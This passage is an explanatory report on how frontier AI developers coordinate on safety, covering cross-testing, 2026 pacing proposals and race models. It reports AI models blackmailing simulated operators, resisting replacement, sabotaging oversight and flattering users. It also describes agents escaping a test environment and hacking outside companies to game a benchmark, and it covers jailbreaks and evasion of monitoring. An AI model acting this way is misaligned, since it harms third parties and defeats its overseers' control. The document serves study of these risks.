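# How Much AI Developers Should Coordinate in the Search for Safe Methods

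## What could AI developers coordinate on, and why might it help or hurt?

Coordination among AI developers is any arrangement by which companies that build AI systems share information, match one another's conduct or bind one another to limits. Examples include publishing a research result that rivals can use and agreeing that nobody will train a more powerful model before a set date. The companies that matter most here are the frontier developers, whose models are at or near the highest capability of the day. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. These companies compete for customers, staff and investors, but they all face the unsolved problem of making very capable AI systems reliably safe. They can work on it separately, exchange findings, pool the work, or agree to slow down while the work continues. Slowing down became a serious proposal in September 2026, when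 the four biggest developers endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

### Safety methods and how they fail

A safety method is a technique for making an AI system behave as intended, or for finding out whether it does. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. In debate, a more experimental method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and the winner is rewarded, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them. In red-teaming,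 testers attack a model, without changing it, to see what harmful behaviour they can provoke.

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists research priorities that more than a hundred specialists discussed. It divides safety research into assessing risks, developing systems that meet a specification, and controlling systems after release, and states that current science does not cover every risk.

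Nobody yet knows which safety methods will work for more capable systems, because each could plausibly fail as models improve. Human feedback depends on raters who can tell good answers from bad ones, so ratings stop being a reliable guide to the truth once a system makes claims that people cannot check. Debate between AI systems helps a human judge assess harder claims, but probably only up to a point. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare a person judging vastly superior debaters to a gorilla judging human ones, and they knew of no highly general system trained through debate. Representation engineering might make a model better at deceiving instead of stopping it from deceiving. Tests may mislead because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,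 a review of the evidence published in February 2026, no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable, and it remains hard to predict whether current safeguards will protect against more capable systems.

Developers usually respond by layering methods, which safety engineers call defence in depth. How much this reduces risk depends on whether the layers fail independently. In an example from Dung and Mai, ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten replace a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred, and harm occurs only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten fail in exactly the same conditions, the probability is one in ten, which is ten times higher than with the single safeguard.

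In this second case, called correlated failure, several approaches fail together because they rest on the same assumption. Dung and Mai looked for it by checking seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged human feedback vulnerable to five of the conditions, and the same five threaten two closely related methods, one that replaces the human rater with an AI and one in which a weaker system supervises a stronger one. These conditions include extreme or sudden jumps in capability, deception that begins early in training, and tasks whose results are as hard to judge as to produce. All three methods are cheap and fit easily into the standard way of training a model. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their ratings are reasoned judgements, most of them not backed by experiments. The analysis is still a reason to doubt that these three popular methods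 provide three separate protections.

### From publishing results to a merged project

Developers could coordinate on this search loosely or tightly. The table runs from the loosest arrangement to the tightest.

| Form of coordination | What developers share | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing results | Finished findings and methods | Nothing; rivals may ignore them |
| Sharing incidents and test findings | Accidents, near-misses and evaluation results | Each company's freedom to keep its failures quiet |
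| Testing each other's models | Access to models, and the tests themselves | Each company's control over who examines its work |
| Common standards | Definitions, thresholds and test procedures | The minimum that every company must do |
| Pooled research | Staff, computing power and plans | What the joint programme works on |
| Agreement on pace | Enough about each company's progress to check compliance | When a company may train or release more capable models |
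| A single merged project | Everything | Everything, since one management decides |

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists most of these forms and gives a reason for each. Reports of accidents keep other companies from repeating them. Rivals who test a model can catch blind spots specific to the company that built it. Pooled computing power lets small developers run tests they otherwise couldn't, and it protects safety work from losing out when capacity is scarce.

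The order is rough because any of these arrangements can be more or less binding. A standard with inspections and fines binds a company more than a research partnership it can leave at will. Agreements on pace vary in the same way. Felstead describes one such scheme, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and stop their own comparable work. Researchers then study the capability and put precautions in place, and work resumes only once it meets set safety thresholds. The scheme might rest on public pressure alone, a contract among the companies, an auditor they all hire, or a law. The pause would be much the same under each, but companies could leave it more easily under some than others.

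Coordination could be as tight as a merger. The closest offer any developer has made is in OpenAI's charter, where OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can) before OpenAI did. Felstead points out that the charter sets no criteria for which projects would qualify.

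### Benefits and costs

The usual argument for coordination is that competition pushes developers to cut safety work. Safety work takes time and money, so a developer that does less of it can release sooner. Its rivals expect to fall behind, so they cut theirs too. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat this race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all took care, yet each expects to gain by taking less. Once everyone has cut back, their relative positions have barely changed, but their systems are riskier. The argument holds only if being first is worth a lot, a condition that formal models of racing make precise. Askell and colleagues concede that this may not be true, since a latecomer can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes.

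Where the condition does hold, a credible joint commitment removes the reason to cut back. Looser arrangements, such as incident reports and cross-testing, may also ease the race a little, even though they don't limit anyone's speed. A company has more reason to be careful when it is confident that its rivals will be careful too, and evidence about their conduct can give it that confidence.

Coordination also spreads good methods and saves repeated work, which would be useful even if nobody were in a hurry. A technique that one company keeps to itself protects only that company's systems. Companies that work in secret also repeat each other's experiments and failures. Askell and colleagues note that patent races stimulate innovation but cause this kind of duplication. Sharing need not put a company at much of a disadvantage. Song and colleagues argue that some safety advances give little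 competitive edge, while an accident anywhere harms everyone. They draw a comparison with Boeing and Airbus, which cooperate on safety information while competing to sell aircraft.

Coordination could also narrow the range of approaches people try. Researchers who read the same early results may settle on one method too soon, and a joint programme has one budget and a limited number of projects. If the favoured method rests on a false assumption, it could fail across the whole industry, and no company would have an alternative ready. However, working separately does not guarantee variety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that models from different developers process information in similar ways and may share weaknesses as a result. Competition can also push companies toward the same cheap methods. Dung and Mai expect private developers to avoid designs that reduce performance,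 because a company that adopted one would risk falling behind. One example is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. If Dung and Mai are right, an agreement that removed the fear of falling behind could widen the range of methods under study.

Tight coordination can also weaken a company's reason to do better than the rest. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has long argued that developers can enter a race to the top, in which rivals raise their safety effort because customers, staff or regulators reward it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how he thinks this works. Anthropic publishes a method that others can adopt. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice.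 Amodei has a stake in this account, but the mechanism is easy to believe. It depends on visible differences between companies, because if every developer must follow the same practice, none can use it to attract recruits. Companies could still compete to exceed a common minimum standard, but a merger would leave very little room for competition. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* does raise the possibility that teams inside one project would still race each other. The paper leaves open whether losing races to the top would outweigh avoiding races to the bottom. According to Forethought's summary, it tentatively concludes that a single project would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power.

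Finally, rivals who meet to discuss safety may also make agreements that reduce competition. Competition that hurts companies often benefits everyone else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which is a collective action problem for sellers but saves their customers money. An agreement to hold back better models resembles an agreement to restrict supply, whatever its motive. Large developers have requested an exemption from antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain competition. Hanley and Rao dismiss this request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). A lawsuit described in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI at the expense of paying subscribers.

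Tighter coordination does not increase all of these benefits and costs together. Publication spreads methods and saves duplicated work with little risk of collusion, but it does almost nothing directly to reduce haste and may draw researchers toward the same idea. An agreement on pace addresses haste directly and leaves each company free to choose its own methods, but it raises the most serious concern about collusion. Pooled research saves the most duplicated work short of a merger, but it poses the greatest risk to variety. Whether developers should coordinate more or less therefore depends on the form of coordination. Someone could consistently support far more sharing of incidents and a firm agreement on pace while opposing a joint research programme, or support only the sharing of incidents.

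### Knowledge, approach and pace

AI developers can coordinate in three ways that are easy to confuse. They can share findings, test results and accounts of accidents. They can agree on which safety methods to work on and how much effort each should get. They can also pace AI development, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

Companies can coordinate in any one of these ways without the others. Two companies might tell each other everything they learn and still back opposite methods, perhaps deliberately, so that they have a fallback if one method fails. Companies might keep their research secret and still agree not to train models above a certain size. Or they might coordinate closely on approach by each taking a different promising method, which would increase the variety of methods tried.

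Common standards need particular care because they can affect knowledge, approach and pace. A standard for reporting accidents concerns knowledge. One that requires a model to withstand certain attacks lets each developer choose how to meet it, while one that specifies the training technique commits every developer to the same approach. If a company may not release a model until the model meets the standard, the standard also affects pace.

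Public proposals often combine agreements on safety standards with agreements on pace. In a single step of his plan, Amodei (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026) asks developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Lawyers have reason to consider the two separately. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

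The separation matters for safety too, because extra time helps only if developers use it well. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, but that another year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on safety research. The benefit depends partly on which methods they pursue. If every developer spends the year refining the same method and its central assumption is wrong, they will gain little, and a pacing agreement alone wouldn't prevent this.

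## What do AI developers coordinate on now?

As of December 2026, AI developers share some information about threats, flaws and test results. Since the summer, they have talked publicly about limiting their pace, and Anthropic has delayed some of its training. But no frontier developer has publicly accepted a speed limit that a rival or a court could enforce, and developers have made almost no agreements about which safety methods to pursue.

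### The Frontier Model Forum

The main standing organisation is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, did not join, and neither did any Chinese developer. Companies outside the forum don't benefit from warnings shared only among members and aren't restrained by the standards members adopt.

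Much of the Frontier Model Forum's work is guidance on testing, which it publishes for anyone to use. One of its technical reports describes how a developer could test whether a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. Novices attempt a simulation of the core steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer measures how much the help raises their success rate. The report also describes safety frameworks, in which a developer decides in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous without adequate safeguards. Guidance like this moves companies towards common standards, but any of them can ignore it.

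Members also share information privately under an agreement they signed in March 2025, which covers flaws in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that cause concern. In 2023 the founders and several philanthropic donors set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety researchers, a tiny fraction of what the companies spend on their own models.

By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to deal with a commercial threat. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that they were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation". This is when a company sends a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which breaks the rival's terms of service. The three companies suspected Chinese competitors of doing this.

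Safety is one reason to stop this, since a copy may gain a model's abilities without its safeguards. But all three companies also lose business when someone copies their models, and they risk little by reporting a copier. A company that reports its own accident risks embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers. The exchange shows that the companies can share information when their interests align, but it is weak evidence that they would share information that hurts them.

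### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models, such as filters, so the other could observe how the models themselves behaved. Both published their results on August 27.

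Anthropic mostly placed the models in long, invented situations and looked for misconduct such as flattering the user, helping with harmful projects, trying to avoid being replaced, and sabotaging human oversight. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be about as well behaved as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worried it more, because they often cooperated when a simulated user asked for help with drug synthesis, weapons or planning an attack. Every model from either company at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator when it had a strong incentive and a clear opportunity. All except o3 also flattered users to some degree, in the worst cases by agreeing with those who seemed delusional.

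OpenAI's tests covered four areas. The Claude models were best at following their developer's standing instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3. They did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often but also made up more answers. In tests of deception and scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall.

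Some of these weaknesses appeared in only one company's models, such as the tendency of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to help with misuse. Outside testing is most useful for finding these, because the developer may not have thought to look for them. Other weaknesses, including flattery, appeared in both companies' models. This is a small piece of evidence for correlated failure, since a customer who switched developers would still have faced the problem.

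The exercise had serious limits. Each company had designed its tests around its own models and knew those models better, so the scores do not rank the models fairly. The situations were artificial, and the models may have recognised them as tests. Most importantly, the companies tested only models that were already public. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the reports came out, so Anthropic's results described an older generation of OpenAI's models. Developers use new models internally before they sell them, and neither company let the other examine a model during that period. The exercise could therefore reveal problems that customers already faced, but it could not stop a dangerous model before its developer began using it.

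### From an employee statement to a White House accord

None of these arrangements limits how fast anyone develops AI. In 2026 developers began to discuss such limits openly. On June 4 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped a locked test environment. They had then hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

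The same month, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, which grew to 1,386 by mid-September. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that nobody has those tools and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone.

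Both management and staff supported the statement. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Individual signers disagreed about what should happen next. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, wrote that pacing would work only if done internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

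Amodei set out a plan on September 12 and gave two reasons for urgency. Since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. He also feared a repeat of the Hugging Face incident with more capable agents. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

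In the first step of Amodei's plan, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other developers and has since begun working with such evaluators. Outside checks matter for any later agreement on pace because rivals are unlikely to trust promises that nobody can verify.

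The other two steps depend on other people. In one, developers in democratic countries would agree on standards and pace, though Amodei conceded that parts of this agreement would be legally difficult without government support. In the other, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The United States has since moved modestly in that direction by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

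Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had all said yes in public by that night, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Parekh also lists Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, as a supporter. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier. OpenAI also confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks before the public agreement.

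On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including internal controls, audits, outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and President Trump called it "morally binding".

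All four commitments concern how each company supervises itself, so a company could honour them and still develop AI as fast as it liked. The accord covers a different group from the Forum, adding xAI and Nvidia, which sells chips to the others. It also extended Amodei's first step, at least on paper, to companies that had made no such promise. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

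An earlier arrangement between the companies and the government was also voluntary. In August the White House brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, who agreed on a framework that lets the government review frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government kept the rules private and that smaller developers were unhappy about it. Outsiders therefore have little way to judge what the companies agreed to.

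### Anthropic's delay

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Alignment means how reliably the model behaves as its developer intends, and the main security goal was to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

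No incident prompted Anthropic's training delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that CEO Dario Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, which *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes as a way to let safety measures keep up. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to help develop more capable ones.

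Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well be a substantial commercial sacrifice, but it probably does little to postpone dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put it into its model of AI progress. The model's median estimate is that dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

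The 14-day wait would delay progress more if Anthropic kept it up while AI research accelerated. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. For the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require, Lifland's estimates are about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126. Each wait would slow researchers only a little, because they would carry on with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker.

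Both analyses find that none of these measures provides the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. But both use the AI Futures Project's model and share any errors it contains, so neither confirms the other. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14-day wait, comparing Anthropic to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

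However, the estimates include only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worth more than the estimated two or three days. The delay also gives Anthropic practice in holding back a model when the model does not meet the company's own standards. But it does not require anything of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI, and they gain an advantage if they keep going.

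### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would bind several companies, so it needs a measure of capability they can all use. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word, given the text before it. If the model gave the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows as p gets smaller. Pretraining loss is the average of this loss over many tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that average, so lower values of either mean better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely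 tokens.

OpenAI published its own loss figures for the first time. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the company's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. These losses are log-perplexity, as Mowshowitz (2026) correctly calls them in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Stanciuc calls them perplexity scores, but perplexity can never be lower than 1. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to below about 2.2. During this seemingly modest drop, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems.

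The argument for measuring perplexity is that everything else a model can do depends on prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. An alternative is to limit computing power, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. A commentator from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, made this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure. By publishing the numbers, OpenAI also let rivals know more about where it stands, but Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage.

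Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. They would need better tools, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer reads the reasoning a model writes down before answering. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

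Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

One problem is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and is rewarded for success. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit based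 on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also objects that companies could cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. This would let them avoid the limit with almost no downside. He also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies into more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

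Kaplan would therefore also have developers track how capable a model is once training is finished, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Pachocki had already said that the limits should use other measurements too, so the two companies mainly disagree about how much the limits should depend on loss. Cheating looks like the hardest to solve of the problems Kaplan raises, because extra measurements help only if somebody can check them. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could do this, but only at Anthropic.

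A limit of this kind is meant to control pace, but it would also affect which safety methods companies study. If a developer may go further only once it can monitor its models better, every developer has a reason to invest in monitoring. That could be a good use of the time, though it could also draw effort away from methods that don't help a company pass the test. Nobody has yet proposed a way to prevent this.

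### What is binding and what is only proposed

The table places each arrangement on the scale from looser to tighter coordination and gives its status.

| Arrangement | Form of coordination | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Publishing results, with some common standards | In use, but members can ignore it |
| Forum agreement on sharing information | Sharing incidents and test findings | Signed by members; does not cover outsiders |
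| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 tests | Testing each other's models | Completed, with no duty to repeat them |
| White House accord | Common standards | Signed by six companies, with only moral force |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Outside checks, which a pacing agreement would need | Unilateral and under way |
| Anthropic's training delay, release pause and 14-day wait | Pace, but for one company only | Unilateral; Anthropic can end them |
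| OpenAI's common capability limits | Agreement on pace | Proposed, with no first limit |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait for all developers | Pace set by law | Proposed |
| International limits | Agreement on pace among governments | Proposed |

Developers share some legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest ones to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. These rules make companies disclose more but don't limit how fast they develop AI.

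Amodei wants Congress to go much further and pass a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is the 60-to-90-day wait, which a qualified agency could lengthen. The government could also block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. According to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, states could still pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that complied would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

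Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project back the first three elements and the power to block models, although they expect bitter arguments over individual decisions. They disagree with Amodei about how to set the pace. Amodei would hold back models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, which requires someone to judge whether the safety work is good enough. Lifland and his colleagues would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. They also think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead over China allows, so the United States would probably also need an agreement with China.

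## Does competition make developers cut corners on safety?

Proposals for pacing AI development usually assume that developers would take more care if they were less afraid of falling behind. Game theorists have worked out when this should be true, and a careful study of research races in biology found roughly the effect they predict. The direct evidence about AI companies is much thinner, consisting mostly of what insiders and experts believe about competitive pressure, plus a few company decisions that have more than one plausible explanation.

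### A race between two developers

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of such a race, which later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then runs its system, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

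A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds instead, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A company that doesn't hate its rival could still have a high e if it feared losing most of its business or believed the rival would use powerful AI badly.

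Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap, Δ. It would like to be completely safe, but every precaution uses up some of its lead. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can still win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. The laggard therefore compares two options:

- If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e when the leader's system works, which is worth (1 − e)s on average.
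- If it overtakes, it gets 1 when its own, less safe system works, which is worth almost s − Δ.

Overtaking is worthwhile when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its safety at or below Δ/e. Going lower would add risk for no benefit, so the leader chooses a safety level of min(1, Δ/e), where 1 is complete safety.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The leader doesn't take more care because it would lose the race. If it chose 0.6, the laggard could let it win and expect a payoff of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or overtake with a safety level just under 0.4 and expect almost 0.4. The laggard would overtake, and the world would be no safer, because the laggard's system would also have about a 60% chance of disaster.

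If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20%. Doubling the gap to 0.4 while enmity stays at 0.5 has the same effect. Enmity is easier to influence than the gap. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. Several of these are forms of coordination, but here they work by making developers mind losing less, even if nobody promises to be careful.

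### More rivals, and more information about them

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk across many possible races, in which each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means ability matters more than corner-cutting. The table applies their formulas with μ = 2, so the strongest possible team leads the weakest by twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

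| Whose capability teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When teams know everyone's capability, this happens because more teams make the race closer. The average gap between the best team and the next is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth of μ with five. But extra teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and they are less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

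In this model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only endanger a race they would have won anyway. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and two teams that learn they are nearly level each have a reason to be less careful than the other. But knowing rivals' capabilities as well as their own doesn't always increase the risk. When μ and e are both 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

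These results depend on the team with the highest score always winning. Real research involves luck, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds it to a two-team version of the model. The paper is about states, but the mathematics would be the same for companies. A team's chance of winning depends on its lead in score multiplied by a number m, called decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10. When m is low, cutting corners barely changes a team's odds, so there is little reason to do it. Risk therefore generally rises with m.

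The role of luck also affects whether sharing information makes the race safer. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, letting rivals see each other's capabilities makes the race safer when m is below about 6, where luck matters more, and more dangerous when m is above that. Openness helps mainly because a weak team can see it is far behind and stop gambling, but when m is high, the harm from close rivals undercutting each other on safety outweighs this benefit. They conclude that openness about capability helps early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which efforts will pay off, and hurts near the end.

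Researchers who modeled the danger of secrecy illustrate it with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of an arsenal they did not have, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The case shows that a developer can race hard to overcome a lead that doesn't exist, but it doesn't test the researchers' model because they chose it as an illustration.

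Another extension fits AI companies more closely. In the basic race, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take less care, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while the other gets part of the benefit. AI developers can do harm without winning, as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents showed.

This theory concerns information about capability, some of which OpenAI and Anthropic gave rivals when they published their pretraining losses. Under the theory, whether that was wise depends on how close and how decisive the race is. Accident reports and safety techniques reveal much less about who is ahead, so these models give little reason to keep them secret, though sharing safety techniques may have a different drawback.

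### Why safer technology may not mean less risk

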